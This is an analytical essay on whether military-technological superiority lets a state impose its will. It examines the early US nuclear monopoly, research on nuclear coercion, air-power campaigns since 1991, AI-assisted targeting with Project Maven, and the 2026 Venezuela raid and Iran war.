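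The early American nuclear stockpile was small. The US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists two weapons at the end of 1945 and 170 at the end of 1949, the year of the first Soviet test. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures. In both sources, the stockpile grows quickly only after 1947.

| Year | Weapons (Department of Energy) | Total yield, megatons (Department of Energy) | Weapons (Gartner) |
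|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

Few Americans knew any of this. Early in 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control, complained that only a handful of officials could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. FAS's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) published extracts from his speech.

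Delivering the bombs would have been harder than the totals suggest. *Tempting Fate* (Avey 2019), a study of why states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them, describes the obstacles. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 American bombers could carry an atomic weapon, and they needed overseas bases to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the teams combined could ready two a day, so assembling the whole 1948 stockpile would have taken most of a month. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command later that year and ordered a practice attack, no crew hit its target. In 303 runs the typical miss was 10,100 feet, almost two miles, which was too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to destroy its target.

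### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, early in its atomic monopoly, the United States offered to give up its bombs on certain conditions. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen as his delegate, presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors, and its inspectors could go anywhere. Countries caught cheating would face punishment, and permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the system was working.

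Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Every country would first ban atomic weapons and destroy its stocks, and controls would follow. He also refused to give up the veto. The commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block the plan, never adopted it.

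Historians still argue about whether either side expected to succeed. Stalin was determined to have his own bomb, and it is hard to think of terms that would have stopped him. But he had good reason to distrust this offer. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and halt its programme while the Americans still had their weapons, and the Americans would still have known how to build more after giving them up. Truman also wanted the other side to take the risk first, and had told Baruch not to throw away the gun until he was sure that nobody else could arm.

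The plan's failure weakens the claim that a monopolist has no need to bargain. Above all, the United States wanted no one else to build the bomb, and short of war it could get that only if Stalin agreed. Washington and Moscow later limited their weapons by treaty, but only after both had large arsenals.

### Berlin

On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside its occupation zone of Germany. The three Western powers had introduced a new currency and were moving towards a separate West German state, and Stalin wanted to stop them. He was challenging the United States, then the only nuclear power, and his own bomb was perhaps a year or two away.

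Truman responded with an airlift, and in July he sent B-29 bombers, the type that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, to Europe as a gesture. The historian David Holloway calls this the most overt use of the bomb in support of American foreign policy in these years, and notes that the aircraft were not equipped to carry atomic weapons. Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. In September he approved a policy paper, NSC 30, which said that the country must be ready to use atomic weapons if war came. He told his defence secretary that he prayed he would never have to decide to use them again, but that he would if necessary.

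The airlift fed the city through the winter, and Soviet forces harassed the aircraft without trying to shoot them down. In May 1949 Stalin lifted the blockade after private talks between American and Soviet diplomats at the United Nations. In return the Western powers ended their own trade restrictions on the Soviet zone and agreed to another meeting of foreign ministers. They kept the new currency and the West German state, and so won on the main issue, but the crisis still ended in a negotiated deal.

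In his chapter on the Soviet Union, Avey argues that the American nuclear monopoly explains why Stalin limited the Berlin confrontation. Stalin chose an isolated city, made few preparations for a wider war and accepted defeat when the airlift succeeded. Avey traces the same caution back to 1945. When Truman refused Stalin an occupation zone in Japan, the Soviet military forbade its ships and aircraft to go near Hokkaido. Soviet troops left Iran in the spring of 1946, and later that year Moscow dropped its demands on Turkey over the straits leading to the Black Sea.

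Avey acknowledges the weak point in his argument. Soviet leaders plainly worried about the bomb in general, but there is little direct evidence that they considered it when deciding what to do about Berlin. They had other reasons to avoid a war so soon after losing more than twenty million people. American recollections also provide little evidence. Truman later suggested that his nuclear threat had driven the Soviet army out of Iran, but Perkovich notes in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (2017) that he never made such a threat.

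### Why Stalin did not submit

Even if the bomb made Stalin careful, it did not make him give up anything he already held, and by 1948 he held most of Eastern Europe. One reason is that American planners did not believe their atomic weapons would win a war quickly. They expected to retreat from the continent to Britain and the Suez area, carry out a slow atomic bombing campaign, and then, as in the Second World War, build up an army large enough to return.

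The Soviet Union could also hurt the United States without atomic bombs, because its army was close to Western Europe. By Avey's figures it had about 175 divisions, with 30 to 35 of them in Eastern Europe, while the Western powers could muster about ten. In November 1948 Truman approved a paper estimating that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months. Some of these estimates were too high. *Sword and Shield*, a set of university lecture notes, says that Stalin had cut his army from 12 million men in 1945 to a little over 3 million in 1947. But nobody in Washington thought the West could hold Europe with the troops it had there. Premise 2 therefore failed, because the Soviet Union could threaten Western Europe in response to American pressure.

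The other way out was to strike first, and some people argued for this in public. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for several years that the West should use its temporary advantage to make Stalin accept international control, under threat of war if he refused. Inside the government, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country had any. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, much of American policy in these years depended on how long officials expected the monopoly to last. It ended on 29 August 1949, sooner than most of them had predicted.

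The fullest official answer came in NSC 68, a review of national strategy that Truman's advisers wrote in the spring of 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test. It considered a preventive attack and rejected it, arguing that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant, that atomic strikes alone would not make the Kremlin surrender, and that Soviet forces could still go on to dominate most of Europe and Asia. That autumn the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if somebody gave him the order.

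The two objections in NSC 68 have different implications for a future leader. Moral reluctance would protect rivals only as long as the leader's government and public felt it. The military objection depended on the forces of the day, which were changing fast. The United States had 1,169 weapons by 1953 and 2,422 by 1955, and by then some of them were hydrogen bombs, which raised the total yield from about 4 megatons in 1949 to 2,880. Believers in technological dominance can fairly argue that the years from 1945 to 1949 tested a small and clumsy monopoly, and that one lasting until 1955 might have given Stalin much less choice. Even then, the Americans would have had to decide what to do with a defeated country of 180 million people.

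### Nuclear threats since 1945

Other states besides the United States have had a nuclear advantage over an opponent, and political scientists have tried to measure how much such an advantage helps. The most sceptical study is *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017). It uses Sechser's collection of 210 explicit threats but counts each threatening state separately, which gives 242 pairs of states. It counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the threatening state did not have to use force. Its results therefore differ a little from Sechser's earlier ones.

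By this measure, nuclear-armed states succeeded in 20% of their threats and other states in 32%. Nuclear states succeeded in only 16% of their threats against countries without nuclear weapons. After controlling for conventional strength, the stakes and other differences between cases, the gap is no longer statistically significant. Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude only that they can find no sign that having the bomb makes threats more effective, not that it makes them less effective. The result was the same when they used arsenal size instead of possession, and when they counted threats as successful even if minor fighting came first.

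Nuclear states succeeded ten times in the data. Three of those successes are the same threat, which the United States, France and Britain made together and which made Serb forces pull their heavy guns back from Sarajevo. George Perkovich, a nuclear policy specialist, writes in his review of the book that some of the others, such as the return of Haiti's elected president in 1994, are almost comic as examples of nuclear coercion. The failures include the American demands that North Korea release the crew of the spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968 and that Iran free the embassy hostages in 1979, though neither country would have lost much by agreeing.

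Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute the failures partly to the limits of nuclear weapons, which can destroy a city but cannot capture it intact, free a hostage or capture a terrorist. Using one would also bring the attacker sanctions, isolation and perhaps new nuclear-armed enemies. A state demanding a change seldom has as much at stake as the state that would have to make it, so the target can reasonably doubt that the threatening state would accept those consequences. In another chapter, they studied 348 territorial disputes and found that states with nuclear weapons won concessions in 35% of cases, compared with 36% for states without them.

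Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), he looked at 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win, even after allowing for conventional forces. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his 2018 book, puts the difference at more than ten to one.

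In Kroenig's explanation, a nuclear crisis is a contest in risk-taking, in which each side raises the danger of war until one gives way. Suppose the prize is worth 1 unit to each state, and a nuclear war would do 10 units of harm to A and 50 to B, because A has more weapons and could destroy some of B's before B launched them. A state should hold out as long as the chance of war is below the value of the prize divided by the sum of that value and the harm from war. That threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, for A and 1/51, or about 2%, for B, so B should give in first. Kroenig argued at the Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, that this holds even when both states could retaliate after any attack.

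The same calculation illustrates his critics' point. If the prize matters ten times as much to B, perhaps because it is B's own territory, B should hold out up to 10/60, or nearly 17%, and A should give in first despite its larger arsenal. In this model, a lead in weapons helps, but a difference in stakes can cancel it.

Much of the disagreement is about which events to count. Kroenig used a general database of international crises, and Sechser and Fuhrmann say that about 85% of the crises in it contain no coercive threat. One entry credits the United States with a victory over the Soviet Union in the Congo in 1964, when American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages and Moscow only complained. They also object that studies based on the database often treat the 1991 Gulf War as a successful crisis for Washington, although the ultimatum to Saddam had failed. These are serious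 faults in evidence about coercion. But Sechser's collection leaves out cases in which states gave way before anyone threatened them, and a large nuclear arsenal may produce many such cases.

The two studies also address different questions. An unanswerable advantage would resemble a nuclear monopoly, but all of Kroenig's crises are between states that both have nuclear weapons, so they provide no direct evidence about monopoly. Sechser and Fuhrmann include cases of monopoly, but few involve a demand that the nuclear state cared about as much as its own survival.

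Later work suggests that the size of the gap between arsenals matters, but the findings conflict on how. According to an Air University review of his 2018 book, *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy*, Kroenig finds that the advantage of a larger arsenal grows as the gap widens. *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, a study of crisis data, finds that a larger arsenal helps when the two are similar in size but gives no advantage when they are very unequal. The study's explanation is that a state facing annihilation will concede before a crisis begins, unless conceding would also destroy it. The very weak states that do enter crises are therefore those that feel they have nothing to lose, and they will run large risks.

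Downes and Glaser (2024) take a middle position in *Compelling with the Bomb*. They find that about 30% of attempts at nuclear compellence succeeded, and argue that these successes came mostly where theory predicts them, including where one side could do far more nuclear damage than the other. The debate over nuclear superiority still matters for policy in Washington. When a congressional commission called in 2023 for a significant build-up to deal with Russia and China together, a Carnegie Endowment article (2023) responded that superiority had often failed to deliver its promised advantages.

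Avey's book offers an explanation for why Stalin was cautious in 1948 while much weaker countries later defied nuclear states. Between 1945 and 2010, nuclear states fought sixteen wars against non-nuclear states, compared with nineteen wars between non-nuclear states. In nearly all of the sixteen, the nuclear state also had the stronger conventional forces. Avey argues that a strong opponent such as the Soviet Union had to be careful because it could do enough harm to make a nuclear strike look worthwhile. Egypt in 1973 or Iraq in 1990 could fight a nuclear state because they posed so little threat to it that the drawbacks of using the bomb would have outweighed the benefits.

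## What does control of the air achieve?

Aircraft with accurate weapons are much easier to use against weak opponents than nuclear bombs. They can hit individual buildings night after night, and their crews usually come home. If premise 1 is right that technology can already let a state see and strike whatever a rival has with little loss to itself, the American air wars since 1991 should show it.

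ACOUP's *Strategic Airpower 101* (2022), an introduction by a military historian, traces the hope of winning wars from the air to the determination never to repeat the trench warfare of the First World War. David Deptula, a retired American general who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, still holds a version of this hope. In *The Enduring Primacy of Air Superiority in Modern Warfare* (2026), he argues that air superiority matters more to victory now than ever because it gives "freedom to attack and freedom from attack." Freedom to attack is close to premise 1, but freedom from attack covers only part of premise 2, since an enemy can retaliate without aircraft.

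### Getting past the defences

An air defence system has long-range radars to watch the sky, command posts to direct the response, and fighters and missile batteries to shoot. Most batteries that can reach high-flying aircraft need their own radar, which gives away its position when it transmits. On the first night of the 1991 Gulf War, American helicopters destroyed two radar sites near the Iraqi border, and stealth aircraft, which barely show up on radar, bombed command centres in Baghdad. Pilotless decoys then led Iraqi batteries to switch on their radars, and other aircraft fired missiles that homed in on the signals. Benjamin Lambeth of RAND wrote in *Technology and Air War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1996) that after a week, allied control was so secure that aircraft could refuel inside enemy airspace. Tankers are large, slow and nearly defenceless, so no air force would send them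 where it expected missiles.

A defender can also keep its radars off. Serb crews did this for much of the 1999 Kosovo war, moving their batteries often and transmitting for only seconds at a time. Lambeth counted only three of their roughly 25 batteries of the main mobile type as destroyed. The crews could seldom use the surviving batteries, and NATO lost two aircraft in 78 days. But the Serb missiles still kept most NATO pilots above 15,000 feet (about 4,600 metres), where it is hard to tell a tank from a tractor.

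Once the enemy's air defences are down, each later strike costs less. In the 2026 war on Iran, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, American aircraft could soon fly with few limits and drop guided bombs costing less than $100,000 each. Missiles fired from a safe distance often cost more than $1 million each.

Having a large modern air force does not guarantee control of the air. Israel won air superiority over Iran in less than four days in June 2025, while Russia had failed to win it over Ukraine in more than three years. CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century* credits Israel's success to an organisation and doctrine built for the task, special forces who prepared the way, and much better intelligence. A weaker state can deny its opponent control of the air, without gaining it itself, by making the sky too dangerous for the opponent's aircraft.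 The Stimson Center's *Airpower is inherently offensive* argues that the weapons for this are relatively cheap and easy to operate.

### The kill chain

Once aircraft can fly safely, they need targets. The *kill chain* is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The US Air Force divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

Attacking a missile launcher mounted on a lorry involves six steps. A satellite or drone detects a possible launcher (find). Analysts confirm what it is and pin down its position (fix), and a sensor keeps watching as it drives away (track). Commanders choose a weapon and an aircraft, weigh the danger to civilians and give approval (target). The aircraft attacks (engage), and somebody checks whether the launcher was destroyed or needs another strike (assess). If any of the first five steps fails, the launcher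 survives. If each of those five steps works nine times in ten, the launcher still survives about 41% of the time.

For most of the period since 1991, the United States could collect far more intelligence than it could examine. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock, but nobody watched the footage. An executive at Maxar, a satellite company, estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to use AI for the initial sorting, and the data company Palantir built it into a single system for choosing and striking targets.

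CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that by 2024 the American headquarters for the Middle East was feeding Maven data from 179 sources, including drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around each possible target on a map. The user picks one, and the system ranks the available aircraft and weapons by time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Previously, staff copied detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, has since let users ask questions about the data in ordinary English.

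*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports the best-known measure of the gain: in exercises, about 20 soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, has said that staff used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. On these rough figures, a cell of 2,000 would shrink to 60 if software did all the assembling, so a cell of 20 must also spend only a third as much human time on analysis.

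The soldiers in those exercises fired at practice targets, which don't hide. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. According to CSIS, the software has improved a great deal since then, so these figures probably understate what it can do now.

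### A thousand decisions an hour

According to Probasco, army leaders hope that Maven will let them make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people in a cell worked in parallel, each would have 72 seconds per decision. The goal includes decisions to reject a target as well as decisions to approve one, so it doesn't mean 1,000 strikes an hour.

Real campaigns have been much slower. American forces declared more than 1,000 targets struck in 52 days in Yemen in 2025, according to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. They reached that number in the first 24 hours over Iran in 2026. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury* reports the claimed total of 5,000 for the first ten days, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count for the first 38 days.

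| Campaign or goal | Number | Period | Average time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen, 2025 | 1,000+ targets | 52 days | 75 minutes |
| Iran, first day | 1,000+ targets | 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| Iran, opening phase | 5,000+ targets | 10 days | 2 minutes 53 seconds |
| Iran, to early April | 13,000+ targets | 38 days | 4 minutes 13 seconds |
| Army goal for Maven | 1,000 decisions | 1 hour | 3.6 seconds |

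These averages don't show how long planners considered each target, because they choose most of the targets for the opening days before a war starts and can spend days on each. The pace over Iran fell once planners had worked through that list. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) counts about 6,000 targets after 13 days, which means the rate had dropped from 500 a day to roughly 330. CSIS attributes the slowdown to the need to rest crews and maintain aircraft, and to the time it takes to identify, check and plan each new target.

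Choosing targets faster also shifts delays to other steps. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) points out that the American system for planning daily air missions still needs 72 hours' notice, and much of the information it needs is in the spreadsheets and slides of individual units. Artillery units that fire faster also run out of ammunition sooner.

The averages do suggest that little time remains for second thoughts. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who fears that human approval could become a formality because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept whatever a machine recommends.

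### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American cruise missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed more than 170 people, most of them children. A preliminary American inquiry attributed the strike to outdated data, according to Just Security. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as a military target. Satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off from the base, painted in bright colours and given playgrounds.

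In March officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Klare, summarising the military's preliminary assessment, writes that the school had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Both could be true, because software that relies on an old label will pass it on much faster than a person would. Later reporting puts more of the blame on people. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the targeting platform had repeatedly displayed warnings to check old intelligence again, and that officers ignored them for "expediency". A week later, in mid-July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that commanders had still not ordered the usual intelligence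 review.

Something similar happened in Belgrade in May 1999, when American bombs killed three people in the Chinese embassy. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency nearby, and its databases still listed the embassy at its old address. Better cameras would not have prevented either mistake, since both buildings stood in plain view. Premise 1 requires a state to know what it is looking at, and that knowledge goes out of date unless people keep checking it.

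Fresh images can mislead too. During the 2019 American raid that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven's software spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the commander ordered an attack on it. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn* that the strike killed two farm labourers and maimed a third. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. Shabibi also examined Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven in late 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Outsiders cannot show that it increased harm either, because the military keeps secret which strikes the software assisted.

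### Hiding, digging and moving

An opponent that knows it is being watched will try to keep its forces from being found and hit. Iraq did this in 1991 with the lorries that launched its Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, the US Air Force's official study, found no firm proof that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Patrolling aircrews saw launchers 42 times but could aim well enough to drop weapons only eight times. Even so, Iraq's launches fell from about five a day in the first ten days to little more than one a day afterwards. Part of that drop may have come from launch crews spending their time hiding, which would be a real but incomplete gain for the attacker.

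Iraq had also hidden much of its nuclear programme. The American target list included two nuclear sites when the war began. UN inspectors, who could visit sites and ask questions, later found more than twenty.

Serb troops in Kosovo hid tanks in barns and built decoys out of wood and plastic sheeting. NATO first said it had hit about 120 tanks and later lowered the figure to 93, while a leaked account of an Air Force ground survey put the number of wrecks at 14. The Serbs had probably towed some wrecks away, so the true number of tanks hit lies in between.

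Digging protects against weapons as well as sensors. The heaviest American bunker-busting bomb weighs about 13.6 tonnes, and the B-2 is the only bomber in service that carries it. The bomb can reportedly penetrate about 60 metres of earth but much less hard rock. An attacker can bury the entrances to a deeper tunnel, but the owner can dig them out again, so the attacker has to keep returning to bomb them.

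Believers in technological dominance can fairly reply that surveillance has improved since the older cases. In 1991 no drone could circle over western Iraq for a day at a time, and few satellites could see through cloud. Today many drones and satellites can, and software can search their images. But hiding has improved too. A Ukrainian drone maker told Air Force Times this year that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

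An army that hides by scattering into barns and tunnels can't gather for an offensive, so control of the air is very effective at stopping conventional invasions. It is much less effective at finding the last launcher or guerrilla, which a state may need to do if it wants to act without its rival's consent.

### Command of the commons

Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, drew this boundary in *Command of the Commons* (2003). He argued that the United States commanded the open sea, space, and the air above 15,000 feet, areas that belong to no state or that others cannot easily contest. Other countries still used them in peacetime, but the United States could get far more military use out of them than anyone else, could threaten to shut others out, and would defeat any state that tried to shut it out.

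Posen called the land, the air below 15,000 feet and the waters near a hostile coast *contested zones*, where weaker opponents could do real damage to American forces. These opponents usually cared more about the outcome than the Americans did, knew the ground, had plenty of men of fighting age, and could buy the weapons they needed cheaply. They had also studied how Americans fight. In Mogadishu in 1993, Somali militiamen shot down two American helicopters with shoulder-fired rockets, and 18 American soldiers died in the battle. In 2011, when the United States had controlled Afghanistan's airspace at high altitude for almost ten years, a Taliban rocket brought down a transport helicopter and killed all 38 people on board.

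Posen concluded that the United States should be selective about where it fought rather than try to dominate everywhere. His argument fits premise 1 fairly well at high altitude but badly near the ground, where most of what governments fight over is located.

### The wars since 1991

The 1991 Gulf War comes closest to a victory from the air. Coalition aircraft bombed for more than five weeks before a 100-hour ground offensive, and about 40 were lost in combat. The bombing had damaged Iraq's position so badly that two days before the offensive Saddam accepted a Soviet plan to withdraw from Kuwait in three weeks. President George H. W. Bush demanded that he withdraw within one week, and the ground troops went in. The coalition could reject the offer because it was able to drive Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. It still met Iraqi generals at Safwan in March to arrange the return of prisoners and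 learn where the mines were.

For the next twelve years American and British aircraft patrolled large parts of Iraq. In the north this helped the Kurds govern themselves without Saddam's agreement, which no treaty had enabled them to do. In the rest of the country he stayed in power until a ground army invaded.

Kosovo is the strongest case that bombing alone can make a government give in. In March 1999 NATO began its air campaign to make the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, accept a settlement for Kosovo, a Serbian province with an Albanian majority, and stop his forces' violence there. NATO leaders expected the campaign to take days, but it took 78. During the bombing, Serb forces drove more than 800,000 Albanians out of the province. NATO widened its targets to include bridges, power stations and factories, and Milošević gave in without a NATO ground attack.

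The war ended through diplomacy. Russia's envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, and Finland's president, Martti Ahtisaari, had agreed terms with the Americans, and on 2 June they put them to Milošević together. By then he could see that Russia would not rescue him. The terms were also milder than those he had refused before the war. They let foreign troops into Kosovo but not the rest of Yugoslavia, put those troops under a UN resolution, and dropped the earlier plan to settle Kosovo's status after three years.

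Scholars still disagree about why Milošević settled. Stephen Hosmer, in a RAND study of the decision, stressed his fear that NATO would go on to wreck the whole economy. Others point to NATO's increasingly open talk of an invasion. Posen argued that Milošević had been trying to split the alliance and settled when that failed, having won slightly better terms. On each of these accounts, NATO needed him to order his army out and conceded something to get him to do it.

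Afghanistan followed the opposite course. In October 2001 American aircraft, guided by small teams on the ground and working with Afghan militias, began attacking the Taliban government, which was sheltering al-Qaeda. The Taliban lost Kabul in five weeks and Kandahar, their last major city, in two months. In December, Taliban leaders had offered to surrender Kandahar in a deal that would have let their leader live in peace, but the United States seemed to have no reason to bargain and ruled out any such arrangement. The Taliban came back as guerrillas. In 2019 American aircraft released more than 7,400 weapons over Afghanistan, the most in at least a decade, and the next February the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban to withdraw its troops. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, gaining far more than they had asked for in 2001.

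In 2003, American ground forces with overwhelming air support took Baghdad in three weeks. Human Rights Watch found that all 50 air strikes aimed at Iraqi leaders during the invasion had missed them, and soldiers eventually found Saddam by questioning people close to his family. Nearly 4,500 Americans died in the eight years that followed, many from homemade bombs beside roads that American aircraft flew over every day. In 2011 the US government wanted to keep a few thousand troops in Iraq, but Iraqi politicians would not give them immunity from local law, so the troops left.

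American forces returned to Iraq in 2014, at its government's request, to fight Islamic State. This time their aircraft and special forces supported Iraqi and Kurdish troops, who retook the territory and suffered most of the deaths. The campaign succeeded, though retaking Mosul alone took nine months. As in Britain's colonial wars, the side with the better weapons needed allies to hold the ground.

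### What the statistics measure

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape examined more than thirty strategic air campaigns between the First World War and the Gulf War. He separated bombing that punishes civilians from bombing that wrecks the target's military plan, which he called *denial*. He found that punishment almost never worked, because modern states can bear a great deal of suffering for territory they care about. Denial worked more often, and he counted the Gulf War as a success for it because Saddam Hussein made a late offer to withdraw. But a state whose military plan has collapsed is also close to losing by force, so denial can be hard to tell apart from defeat.

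Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, tested similar ideas statistically on every attempt at coercion by air power from 1917 to 1999. The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013) quotes their count of 19 successes in 53 cases, or 36%. Success was more likely when the target's military was vulnerable, but not when its civilians were, and less likely when the attacker demanded a change of leadership. With so few cases, the success rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. It is therefore hard to distinguish from the 41% that Sechser found for military threats in general, which suggests that control of the air does not make demands unusually persuasive.

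The result for battles is quite different. Saunders and Souva (2020), in *Air superiority and battlefield victory*, identified which side, if either, had air superiority in the decisive battle of each conventional war from 1932 to 2003. Air superiority significantly raised a country's chance of winning both the battle and the war. It predicted victory better than the type of government, the way the army fought or a general measure of military power.

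Their study covers only wars between regular armies, however, and many weak opponents avoid fighting that way. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), Ivan Arreguín-Toft looked at wars of every kind between very unequal sides. He measured each side's strength by multiplying its armed forces by its population, halved the strong side's total to allow for its other commitments, and kept the conflicts in which that total was still at least five times the weak side's. The strong side won about 71% of them between 1800 and 1998, but the weak side's share of wins rose from 12% in the first half of the nineteenth century to 21% in the second half, 35% in the first half of the twentieth, and 55% after 1950.

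Arreguín-Toft argues that the result depends on whether the two sides fight in the same way. When they did, army against army or guerrillas against counter-guerrilla forces, the weak side won 23% of the time. When their approaches differed, as when guerrillas refused battle with a conventional army, it won 64%. Air superiority helps most in conventional battles, which a weak side has good reason to avoid.

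*Rage Against the Machines* (2009), by Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, is a study of 286 insurgencies. It argues that armies became worse at defeating rebels after the First World War because soldiers in vehicles learn less from local people than soldiers on foot who buy their food in the villages. Drones may have made this problem better or worse. They can watch far more people than a patrol can, but they cannot pick up what residents would tell a soldier in conversation.

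Weak sides won most often in the years when aircraft became most powerful. This does not prove that technology was useless after 1950, because by then weak sides also had superpower patrons, nationalism had spread, and strong states were often fighting for things they could do without.

The two sets of findings are consistent because they measure different things. Suppose a government must win the fighting and then get the losers to accept something, and that they accept 40% of the time. If air superiority raises the chance of winning the fighting from 50% to 95%, it raises the chance of achieving the whole aim from 20% to 38%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how control of the air can nearly double a state's chance of success and still leave it more likely to fail than succeed. Even certain victory would raise that chance only to 40%, unless the state chose an aim that the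 losers did not have to accept.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

The United States chose an aim of that kind in Venezuela on 3 January 2026. More than 150 aircraft took part in an operation that struck the country's air defences and covered the helicopters carrying special forces into Caracas. The soldiers seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife and were over the sea within a few hours. The operation killed dozens of Venezuelans and Cubans but no Americans. The Americans flew Maduro to New York to face drug charges. According to reporting cited by CSIS, the operation made some use of Claude through a Palantir system.

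Every step of the kill chain worked, and the raid did not depend on the prisoner's consent. It succeeded where the 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders had failed because American intelligence had spent months learning where he slept and soldiers went in to capture him.

Maduro's government remained in place after his capture. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over within days, with most of the same ministers and generals. President Trump wanted access to Venezuelan oil and cooperation from whoever ran the country, and the raid had secured neither. He warned Rodríguez that she could fare worse than Maduro if she did not do what was right, and his officials began talking to her.

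## What has the war on Iran in 2026 shown?

Eight weeks after American soldiers took Maduro from Caracas, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. On 28 February 2026 they launched hundreds of air strikes across the country and killed Ali Khamenei, its supreme leader since 1989, along with several other senior officials. American and Iranian negotiators had spent the previous three weeks discussing Iran's nuclear programme. President Trump at first described an operation of four to five weeks. In early December, more than nine months into the war, the United States and Iran were still exchanging strikes and had not agreed on how to stop.

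The attackers could find and hit targets very quickly, though some were wrong, such as the school at Minab. The war therefore mostly tests premise 2, that the rival cannot block or punish the attack, and premise 3, that the leader does not need the rival's cooperation.

### From the first strikes to the stalled talks

Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at Arab states on the Persian Gulf. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow channel between Iran and Oman that carries nearly a fifth of the world's oil and natural gas supply, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In March Iran rejected a ceasefire proposal, mocking Washington for "negotiating with itself".

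On 5 April Trump threatened to bomb every bridge and power plant in Iran unless it accepted a deal by the evening of 7 April. Iran rejected a Pakistani plan for a 45-day truce and made a ten-point proposal of its own, and on 8 April the two sides agreed to stop fighting for two weeks. The threat may have hastened the truce, but it did not keep the strait open. Also on 8 April, Israel bombed Lebanon heavily. Iran and Pakistan said the truce covered Lebanon, the United States and Israel said it did not, and Iran resumed its blockade.

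Vice President JD Vance then took a team of 300 to Islamabad for talks on 11 and 12 April, but the talks failed. The United States responded with a naval blockade of Iran. Each side was now holding up the other's trade, and on 21 April Washington extended the ceasefire indefinitely.

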